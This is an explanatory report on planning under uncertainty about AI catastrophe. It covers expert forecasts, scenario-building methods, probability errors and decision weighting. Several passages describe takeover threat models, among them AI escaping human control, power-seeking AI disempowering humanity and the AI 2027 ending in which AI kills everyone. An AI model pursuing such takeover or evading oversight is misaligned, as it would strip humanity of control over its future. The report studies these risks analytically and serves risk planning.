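# Reasoning over scenarios of AI risk, and how much weight each possible world should get

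## Scenarios, probabilities and the choice of what to do

Scenario reasoning about AI risk is a way of planning against AI catastrophe that starts from several possible futures instead of a single forecast. People who fund research, run laboratories or write regulation use it because they do not know how capable AI systems will become, how soon, or how hard the systems will be to control. They have to decide which futures to consider, how probable each one is, and how much each should count in a plan. A future's weight in the plan can differ from its probability, because in some futures nothing the planner does will change the result.

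Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes. The usual fear is that badly aligned systems far more capable than people would cause one. Timelines are a probability distribution over when AI of a stated capability will arrive, so a person with "short timelines" puts much of the probability on the next few years.

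### The basic terms

The remaining terms come from decision theory and apply to any choice under uncertainty, such as a fishing skipper's decision at dawn whether to sail.

A world is one way things might be, complete in every detail that matters to the decision. In one of the skipper's possible worlds, a gale reaches the fishing ground at noon. The price of timber that day doesn't affect her choice, so it isn't part of the description. A scenario is a described future that stands for a group of similar worlds. "A stormy day", for example, covers the gale at noon, the gale at two o'clock and everything close to them. Nobody can list every world, so people plan with scenarios.

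A credence is the probability that a person gives to a world or a claim. If the skipper thinks a storm is about as likely as drawing a red ball from a bag of ten balls, three of them red, her credence in a storm is about 30%. Another skipper with a better barometer may reasonably have a different credence.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Suppose the boat has a 40% chance of damage given a storm, and none in calm weather. The overall chance of damage is then much lower than 40%, because the storm may not come. To find it, the skipper multiplies each conditional probability by her credence in the condition and adds the results:

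P(damage) = P(storm) × P(damage given storm) + P(calm) × P(damage given calm) = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0 = 12%.

Expected value is the average of an option's possible results, weighted by probability. If a trip earns €2,000 in calm weather and loses €3,000 in a storm, and credence in a storm is 30%, sailing has an expected value of 0.7 × 2,000 − 0.3 × 3,000 = €500. No single trip will earn €500, but the figure is useful for comparing options. Staying in port earns nothing, so sailing is better on average until credence in a storm passes 40%.

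### Prediction, condition and decision

People discussing AI risk often fail to separate the questions of what will probably happen, what would happen if some condition held, and what to do. A person can answer one of these questions without answering the other two.

Some of the starkest claims in the debate are conditional. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects disaster on the present course, said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that superintelligent AI would go "catastrophically wrong" if humanity built it with current methods and current understanding. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same kind of claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) summarises. A reader could accept this claim and still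 expect no catastrophe, because she expects governments to stop the work or researchers to find better methods first. To turn the claim into a prediction, she must also estimate the probability that humanity will build superintelligent AI with current methods and understanding.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) about a catastrophe in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gives this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. The figure is 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. With no assumption about pace,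 it is 5%, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. One person could consistently hold all three views, because someone unsure how fast progress will be should give an overall probability between her answers for the slow and rapid cases.

Probability estimates also depend on what people are assumed to do about the risk. In a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over a five-year period. They thought 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if nobody acts to reduce the risk, but only five if people adopt pragmatic mitigations (University of Queensland, 2026). Quoting the figure of 18 as a forecast would assume that nobody acts. The study also set a far lower threshold for catastrophe than the Forecasting Research Institute did: more than a million deaths, more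 than $100 billion in losses, or what IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) calls civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

To make a decision, a planner needs more than either kind of probability: a list of available actions, and a view of what each would change and how much the results matter. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, says in an interview with 80000_Hours (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that even a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to roughly 80 million expected deaths. A person can therefore think a disaster very unlikely and still put its prevention first. Two people with the same credences can also choose differently if only one of them can do something about the danger.

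Conditional probabilities can mislead planners about which actions would reduce risk. A storm is more likely when the barometer is falling, but holding the needle still would not prevent the storm. Similarly, a higher risk given rapid progress does not by itself prove that slowing progress would lower the risk. That conclusion needs a causal argument, and the institute's forecasters gave one when they argued that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

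### How far forecasts differ in 2026

Informed people disagree widely about the risk of AI catastrophe. According to TVW, Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He added, according to the International Business Times, that nobody knows how to estimate that chance.

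AI Impacts, a research project that has polled AI researchers since 2016, collected answers for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The project asked respondents for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was about 18%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave high estimates, with 26% of respondents putting the chance at 25% or more.

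That 10% and the Forecasting Research Institute's 5% come from different questions, so they don't show that one group is twice as worried as the other. AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment and set no date, while the institute asked about mass death by 2100. *How It Could Go*, Globaïa's collection of published estimates, finds that "p(doom)", the popular shorthand for the probability a person gives to advanced AI ending badly, covers at least four different questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly.

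Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a separate survey of researchers' worries, in which only 3% were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. This is compatible with a median of 10%, because a researcher may give extinction a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about misuse this year.

Survey results also depend on who responds. About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and the sample probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Nobody knows the net effect on the estimates of risk.

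Wording and sampling do not explain all of the disagreement. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to work on the same question, the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%.

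Forecasts of arrival dates are about as scattered, and they depend heavily on how the arriving technology is defined. Most refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that can do most of what people can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition: a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

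The 2050 figure is itself conditional, which readers easily miss. If the numbers are treated as one person's view, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, not 50%. It reaches 50% some time between 2050 and 2065.

AI Impacts got two very different dates from the same population of researchers. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be automated by 2098. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* had reported a similar gap a year earlier, with dates of 2047 and 2116.

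Ord told 80,000 Hours that his median estimate for the arrival of AI able to transform the world is 2038, with an 80% interval that runs from about three years to more than a century. Some researchers think AGI is already here. When the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, 22% said that AGI exists and 4% said that nobody can build it, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The sample is small and the poll defined AGI more loosely than the institute did, so the result reflects the definition of AGI more than the state of the technology.

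Finding the right expert and adopting that person's forecast would only partly remove a planner's uncertainty, because that expert would still consider several futures plausible. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty contributed about equally to the variation in the institute's expert forecasts.

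### Three invented worlds

The following example and its numbers are invented. A planner heads a small foundation that funds AI safety work. For her, success means that AI far beyond human ability arrives and people keep control of their future. She sorts the possibilities into three worlds by how hard success is.

In world A, which is safe by default, ordinary engineering and commercial pressure are enough to produce systems that do what their developers intend. In world B, which is contested, the outcome depends on the quality of the research, the rules governments adopt, and luck. In world C, which is nearly hopeless, alignment is so difficult or the race to build AI so fast that almost every path ends in an AI takeover.

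| World | Credence | Chance of success in that world | Share of overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, safe by default | 35% | 98% | 34.3 points |
| B, contested | 25% | 50% | 12.5 points |
| C, nearly hopeless | 40% | 2% | 0.8 points |
| All three | 100% | | 47.6% |

As in the skipper's calculation, each entry in the last column is the planner's credence in a world times the probability of success in that world. The entries add up to 47.6%, the planner's overall probability of success.

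The overall 47.6% chance of success describes her situation poorly, because only world B resembles a coin toss, and she thinks B is the least likely world. She has 75% of her credence in worlds where the result is close to settled. World A supplies 72% of the chance of success (34.3 of 47.6 points), and world C supplies about 75% of the chance of failure (39.2 of 52.4 points). A good outcome would therefore mean she had probably been in A, and a bad one that she had probably been in C.

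The planner now has a prediction and three conditional probabilities, but she can't yet decide what to fund, because the table doesn't show how much a grant would change the odds in each world. World C is the most probable, world A accounts for most of the probability of a good outcome, and world B has the most uncertain outcome. Which world should she have in mind when she decides?

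## Building a set of AI scenarios and judging how likely each is

The probabilities in the planner's table in the invented example add up to 100% because her worlds are exclusive (no two can both be the real one) and exhaustive (one of them must be). She achieved this by dividing a single scale, how hard success is, into three parts. People who write full scenarios about AI vary many things at once, and few of their sets are both exclusive and exhaustive. How they build a set therefore affects what anyone can say about its probabilities.

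### Scenario planning before AI

Herman Kahn turned scenarios into a planning tool in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute. No two countries had ever fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides, so he had no past cases to count. He wrote out imagined sequences of events and looked for the points where someone's decision could change the course of a crisis. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener applied the method to politics, economics and technology.

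Pierre Wack developed the method for business at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the early 1970s. In two articles for the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, he recalled that his team's first scenarios combined obvious uncertainties, such as a high or low oil price, and that managers learned nothing new from them. The team then separated what past events had settled from what was still open. Wack explained that after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach the cities downstream within days, although people there have seen nothing yet. His planners concluded by similar reasoning that oil-exporting countries would soon have the motive and the power to raise prices. Those countries did so in October 1973, and Shell was better prepared than its rivals.

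The episode made scenario planning famous, but it is weak evidence that scenarios predict well, because people seldom retell the cases in which a company's scenarios were wrong.

### Parameters, values and combinations

Convergence Analysis, a think tank that works on risks from advanced AI, set out a version of the method for AI in February 2024. The group started from the poor record of AI forecasts. In a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, predictions about AI progress only narrowly beat chance. The group's scenarios concern transformative AI, AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

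Building scenarios begins with choosing parameters, the uncertain features of the world that determine which actions would help. Common choices are timelines, the difficulty of alignment, and the speed of takeoff, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. One planner may be able to change a parameter that another has to accept. For example, a legislature can change national law, which a small foundation has to take as given.

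The planner then lists the values each parameter could take. The AI company Anthropic used one parameter, the difficulty of making AI safe, with optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic values. The economist Anton Korinek also used one, the arrival of AGI, with three values: business as usual, about 20 years, and about five years. Convergence Analysis combined these two parameters in a grid of nine scenarios.

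A planner's preference on one parameter can depend on the value of the other, so she has to look at the combinations in the grid as well as at each list. Considering each parameter separately, she may prefer late arrival to early arrival and easy alignment to hard alignment. But if alignment is easy, she might prefer early arrival, because people would get the benefits sooner.

The number of scenarios grows quickly as parameters are added. Ten parameters with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 scenarios, and spending one minute on each, without breaks, would take almost 19 years. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield studied European competition law under five uncertain features of AI development, which gave 486 combinations. They examined the features mostly one at a time, which made the work feasible but missed most combination effects. Kyle Kilian and colleagues listed 14 parameters, which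 gave 15,116,544 combinations. According to Convergence Analysis, a person can reason directly through a set of scenarios only if it has no more than about four to six parameters.

The next step is therefore to prune the set. Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts on each parameter, then used general morphological analysis, a computational method for finding which values fit together, to arrive at four scenarios. This makes a huge set manageable, but as Convergence Analysis points out, the four scenarios describe clusters of expert opinion and predict only as well as the experts do. A group that uses scenarios because it distrusts forecasts can easily end up relying on those same forecasts at this step.

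Another way to handle many parameters is to draw the links between them. Sam Clarke and colleagues mapped 26 parameters that influence the probability of catastrophe, each with its own sub-parameters. A planner can represent a proposed action as a change to one parameter and trace the effects through the diagram. But the diagram has to be right from the start, and nobody has observed the events it describes.

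The last step is to test strategies against the scenarios that remain. Convergence Analysis' research agenda, *AI Clarity*, treats this as one half of scenario planning and exploring the scenarios as the other. A planner can ask whether a strategy blocks a threat model (a described route to catastrophe) or supports a theory of victory (a described route to lasting safety). In a later article on theories of victory, Convergence Analysis suggests that a plan able to cope with every plausible scenario will probably be a list of conditionals that set out which goal to pursue in each scenario, and how.

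"Lasting" is a demanding requirement because even a small yearly risk adds up. If a strategy holds the risk of catastrophe at a constant 1% a year, the risk over 100 years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Convergence Analysis therefore wants strategies under which the yearly risk keeps falling.

Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* lists one example of such testing, a December 2024 comparison of cooperative AI development, a race for strategic advantage and a global moratorium under different timelines and levels of alignment difficulty. Few strategies do well in every scenario. When a strategy works in some scenarios and fails in others, Convergence Analysis concedes, the planner has to decide which group is more likely. Planners can delay that judgment for several steps, but they can seldom avoid it. This report later covers methods for planners who can't agree on the probabilities,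 such as robust decision making.

A planner can also start from events instead of parameters. Marie Davidsen Buhl of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, proposed a team that would prepare AI safety groups for particular shocks within about five years. Her examples include a war between the United States and China, strong evidence that human-level AI is less than a year away, and an AI accident that changes what voters will support. Several of these could happen in the same year, so their probabilities needn't add up to 100%. This is fine for a crisis drill but would be a serious fault in a table like the planner's, where each percentage point given to one world has to come from another.

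### Governance scenarios and ten possible endings

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes four courses that governments might take. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere and eventually use them. In "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligent AI and control its development worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with private companies in the lead. In "Threat of Sabotage", rival states slow AI progress by threatening to wreck each other's projects. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of AI escaping human control as low in "Off Switch and Halt", high in "US National Project" and "Light-Touch", and moderate in "Threat of Sabotage".

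More than one of these scenarios could happen. Light-touch government could last for three years and then give way to a national project, which could end in a halt. Barnett and Scher show such transitions in a diagram and call the scenarios illustrative, because they expect reality to mix them. The set omits some possibilities, such as a Chinese project taking the lead or a technical barrier stopping progress. The diagram also leaves out catastrophes, because it assumes that people avoid them at every step. A reader who divided 100% among the four scenarios would be estimating how likely each policy is, and would still have to estimate how likely each one is to end well.

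The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, worked much more systematically. It began with 25 parameters and kept nine that had as little causal influence on one another as possible. It then turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether anyone knows how to align AI systems that people can no longer check, or whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers.

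The team then removed combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of the 512 combinations, so a few rules can remove most of them, and each rule deserves scrutiny. One rule excludes an all-out race between the American and Chinese governments if AI cannot yet speed up AI research. CFG reasons that governments would not make AI a national security priority without such gains. This forecast could be wrong. In the late 1950s, for example, American politicians demanded more missiles because they wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead.

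Another rule excludes worlds without an international agreement in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone else but the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The rule is correct if the front-runner is American. But an American developer that has fallen behind is also "less than a year ahead", so the rule, taken literally, removes every world without an agreement in which a Chinese developer leads by a year.

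CFG also dropped a combination it considered plausible, in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It wanted a manageable number of scenarios, and policymakers have more to learn from the cases with misuse. This makes sense for a policy exercise, but it means that the probabilities of the remaining scenarios must add up to less than 100%.

The published set, CFG's *The future of AI*, has five main scenarios with two endings each. In Plateau, AI progress stalls, and in Big AI, a few companies dominate. The others are Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. The original 512 combinations of yes-or-no answers covered every possibility without overlapping, because each question has exactly one true answer. Grouping and rewriting the combinations made the boundaries between scenarios less clear. Some scenarios have the same early years and diverge only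 at a particular event, and CFG notes that one Diplomacy ending may come to resemble Arms Race or Take-off.

The CFG team decided against assigning likelihoods so that readers would think about each path instead of asking which one would happen. Even so, CFG lists among its main conclusions that futures without disruption from AI are unlikely. The number of disruptive endings among the ten can't support that claim, because the team chose which endings to include based on what it found useful to write about. The claim needs separate evidence, and CFG offers some by arguing that existing AI systems are enough to change the nature of work.

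### Ways to survive, and a probability of doom

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, presents a set of scenarios designed to be assigned probabilities. It starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise fails, and the paper describes two ways for each to fail.

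- Technical plateau: science proves too hard, and nobody manages to build extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable the systems that have destructive goals.

They treat the four as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. To get the probability of doom, they multiply together the chances that each layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. The table shows five imaginary people's estimates of the chance that each layer works, given that the earlier ones have failed.

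| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The alignment fan's calculation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%. None of these figures is directly comparable with a survey answer about extinction by 2100, because "destroyed" also includes near-extinction and the loss of meaningful human choice, and the period covered is a few thousand years.

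Multiplication turns moderate disagreements into enormous ones. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a difference in the chance of survival, but the two chances of survival are 34% and 99.99%, a ratio of about three. They also put the chance of doom between 24% and 81% for a hesitant pessimist, who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working. The lower figure should be 32%, which is 0.75⁴.

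Their main conclusion does not depend on either slip. Suppose a person gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity. To keep the risk of doom below 5%, she still has to believe that alignment or oversight would work more than 75% of the time in the remaining cases. The philosophers think each layer faces difficulties too serious to justify the strong optimist's confidence, and they conclude that the risk is at least 5%.

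The survival stories overlap, since humanity could ban research that would have failed anyway. The method avoids counting any world twice by asking about each layer only in the cases where the earlier ones have failed. It is harder to make sure the list of stories is complete. The calculation assumes that humanity is certain to be destroyed if all four layers fail, but Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other survival stories and leave it to the reader to add them. A fifth layer that works 20% of the time would lower the moderate optimist's figure from 6.25% to 5%, the level they call significant.

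The words "given that the earlier ones have failed" have an even larger effect. Suppose a person believes there are two equally likely kinds of world. In the easy kind each layer fails 10% of the time, and in the hard kind each fails 90% of the time. She would rightly give any one layer, considered alone, a 50% chance of failing. Multiplying four such estimates gives 6.25%, but the correct chance that all four fail is the average of the two kinds of world, (0.01% + 65.6%) ÷ 2, or about 33%. Once the first layer has failed, she is probably in the hard kind and should expect the others to fail too. Fierce competition between countries is one such common cause of failure, since it would make a ban less likely and leave developers less time for alignment and oversight.

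### Why detailed stories seem more probable

Individual probability estimates can be wrong even when the set of scenarios and the arithmetic are sound. Two well-studied errors raise people's estimates when they think in scenarios.

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments showing that people often break a basic rule of probability, that two things together cannot be more probable than either of them alone. In the most famous experiment, they described a woman called Linda who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Of the 142 undergraduates they asked, 85% said she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Physicians made the same mistake about patients. On average, 91% of them ranked a common and a rare symptom together as more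 probable than the rare symptom alone.

Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. (These are geometric means, which suit very small probabilities because a single high answer affects them less.) Similarly, the analysts gave a probability of 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

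No analyst contradicted himself, because each saw only one version of a question. The added event made a break in relations seem more likely by supplying a cause, since a break is easier to imagine after an invasion than without any apparent reason. Scenario writers include causes deliberately, because a story without them is useless for planning, but those causes also make the scenario seem too likely.

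Critics such as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer object that "probable" can mean "plausible" in everyday speech, and that people reason better about counts than about percentages. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support him. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the higher figure for the combination. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, 25% did. The objection about the meaning of "probable" applies less to the Istanbul result, because those analysts gave numerical probabilities. The finding about counts suggests that a planner could imagine 100 futures and ask in how many of them the invasion happens, and then in how many of those the suspension follows.

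The other error is that people give a broad possibility a higher total probability when they judge its parts separately. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students about causes of death. Students who judged all natural causes together put them at 58% of deaths. Those who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave figures that added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, such as accidents and homicide, the total rose from 32% to 53%. Students who judged the parts thought of cases that the broad label had not brought to mind.

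Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who tracked political experts' forecasts for two decades, looked for this effect in scenario exercises and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had hoped the exercises would make experts more open-minded. Participants considered possible futures for Canada, including Quebec's secession, and for Japan, and they estimated the probability of broad outcomes and of the narrower routes to each. They found something believable in many of the routes and raised their estimates so much that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The exercises did not make the forecasts more accurate.

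Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. The foxes were generally better forecasters, but they inflated their total probabilities the most because they more readily saw how each scenario could come true. Being open-minded about scenarios therefore doesn't protect against this error and may make it worse.

The planner in the invented example could easily make the same mistake. She gave world C, the nearly hopeless one, 40%. Suppose she now divides it into three stories: alignment is too hard, the race is too fast, or a single reckless company ruins everything. She gives them 25%, 20% and 15%, which add up to 60% and bring the total with A and B to 120%. When she scales everything down to 100%, C gets 50%, A about 29% and B about 21%. Her overall chance of success falls from 47.6% to 40%, although she has learned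 nothing about the world. To avoid this, she should divide all three worlds equally finely, or fix the total for C before dividing it.

People also give too little weight to possibilities that a list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with a branch for "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major branches, the share given to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to about 47%, but it rose to only 14%. Readers of a published scenario set also see a shortened list, so they will probably give too little weight to the worlds it leaves out.

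### Multiplying too many stages

Someone who has learned to distrust detailed stories may break a claim into stages, estimate the probability of each and multiply. This is good practice if the estimates are right, but when each is a little too low, the product will be far too low, and the person may mistake the small number for a sign of rigour.

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. He gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. That alone doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but the reasoning had a weakness. A candidate who survives three stages has shown that he is stronger than most people thought, so his chance of surviving the fourth should go up. Yudkowsky calls this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people list many stages, fail to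 update on the success of the earlier ones, and forget that there may be other routes to the same result.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known calculation of this type about AI. Carlsmith, a philosopher, broke the risk by 2070 into six claims, each conditional on those before it. The first is that it will be feasible to build advanced AI systems that plan and act for themselves, the fifth is that such systems will permanently disempower humanity, and the last is that this would be an existential catastrophe. He gave the claims probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small increases at each step are enough to produce that change. Raising each of the first five figures by ten percentage points and the last to 100% gives nearly 13%.

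The error makes the outcome at the end of the chain look too unlikely. Listing six things that must go wrong tends to make catastrophe seem improbable, and listing six things that must go right tends to do the same for survival. A planner can check for the error by building both chains. If she gives each of six steps to catastrophe a 70% chance, the product is about 12%, and six such steps to safety give another 12%. If the future must end in one or the other, the two should total 100%, not 24%, so at least one chain must have estimates that are too low or must omit other routes.

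### AI 2027 as a test case

*AI 2027*, the most widely read AI scenario of recent years, can lead readers into both kinds of error. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as the company uses AI to speed up its own AI research. OpenBrain's systems are better at programming than the best humans by March 2027, and superintelligent AI exists by the end of that year. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China and AI systems eventually kill humanity. In the other, it slows down and people keep control, though a small group holds most of the power.

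The authors called the story their best guess, based on trends, war games and expert comments, but did not claim that events would follow the plot. Kokotajlo had some credibility as a forecaster because of his 2021 story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which CFG drew on when choosing its parameters. But a best guess at a whole sequence of events can be very improbable, just as the best guess at the finishing order of 20 horses is.

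Many readers took the title as a prediction that superintelligent AI would arrive in 2027. The American vice president, J. D. Vance, said in May 2025 that he had read the work, and it became a reference point in arguments about how soon the danger would come. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later. Someone who gives 2027 a 15% chance, and every other year less, may still think it 80% likely that superintelligent AI will arrive after 2027. When Kokotajlo moved his own estimate back, *The Guardian* made the revised forecast sound like a change of schedule, reporting in January 2026 that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity.

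Others criticised the calculations behind the dates. In June 2025 a pseudonymous physicist, titotal, examined the authors' model for forecasting when AI would match the best programmers. Part of the model assumed that the length of tasks AI could complete would grow faster and faster, along a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. The forecast date hardly changed when titotal assumed that present-day systems were much weaker, which suggested that the result depended more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the data. The authors accepted some of the criticism and revised the model.

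Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. It found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted speed, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. If progress ran at that speed from April 2025 onward, the superhuman programmer would arrive around March 2028 instead of March 2027.

The grade gives information about speed, but it does not mean that the scenario was 65% right or has a 65% chance of coming true. The authors graded their own work, and 2025 was the easiest year of the scenario to predict, since most of its predictions continued trends that were already visible. The most important claims for judging the risk of catastrophe are about when AI takes over AI research and what goals the resulting systems have. As of October 2026, the scenario has not yet reached those events,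 so they cannot be graded. Several of the measures are also likely to rise and fall together because they depend on the same chips and research, so a good or bad year is weaker evidence than the number of graded predictions suggests.

CFG used the scenario more carefully when it built its own set. It ignored the plot and used one projection, that the leading AI company's computing power would grow 3.4-fold a year, as a benchmark for its own growth rates, which range from 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold. A projection like this has a clear meaning, and anyone can check and revise it separately from the rest of the scenario.

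The planner with the three worlds can treat the story similarly. *AI 2027*, with all its dates and characters, deserves almost none of her 100%. The much larger group of worlds in which AI soon speeds up its own development may deserve a substantial share, but it has no row in her table because the table sorts worlds by how hard success is. The ending in which people slow down and keep control fits best in world B, because a decision made the difference. The ending in which AI kills everyone could belong in B or C, depending on whether a different decision would have saved them.

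## Weighting worlds by how much an action changes them

To choose a grant, the planner needs to know whether her choice would change the outcome in each world. If every grant leads to the same outcome in one of the three worlds, that world gives her no reason to prefer one grant to another, even if she thinks it is the most likely.

### Credence times leverage

Suppose the fishing skipper thinks there is a 20% chance that the harbour master will close the port at dawn. If he does, she earns nothing, whether she planned to sail or stay. If he leaves it open, sailing is worth €500 on average and staying is worth nothing. The possible closure reduces the expected advantage of sailing from €500 to €400, but sailing remains the better choice unless she is certain the port will close.

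In general, the expected value of an action *a* is the sum, over all worlds *w*, of the credence in each world times the value of the action's result there:

V(a) = Σ P(w) × V(a, w).

To compare *a* with an alternative *b*, which may simply be doing nothing, the planner subtracts one sum from the other:

V(a) − V(b) = Σ P(w) × [V(a, w) − V(b, w)].

The difference in square brackets is the action's leverage in that world, meaning how much it improves the expected outcome if that world is the real one. A world's decision weight is its credence times this leverage. If both actions lead to equally good results in a world, the leverage is zero and that world does not affect the comparison. This is ordinary expected value, so the substantive disagreements are about how large the leverage is.

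Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, used the same product to compare kinds of AI safety work in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). The product is the probability of facing a problem times the probability that one more unit of work would solve it. An unlikely problem can therefore deserve more work than a likely one. If it is a fifth as likely, but an extra year of work is ten times as likely to solve it, that year is worth twice as much spent on the unlikely problem.

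Leverage also depends on how valuable success is. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on when to spend resources on AI risk, multiplies the reduction in the risk of an AI takeover by the value of the future if no takeover happens. Avoiding a takeover is less valuable if a dictator would then rule the world. In the invented example, success is equally valuable in all three worlds, so leverage is the increase in the probability of success.

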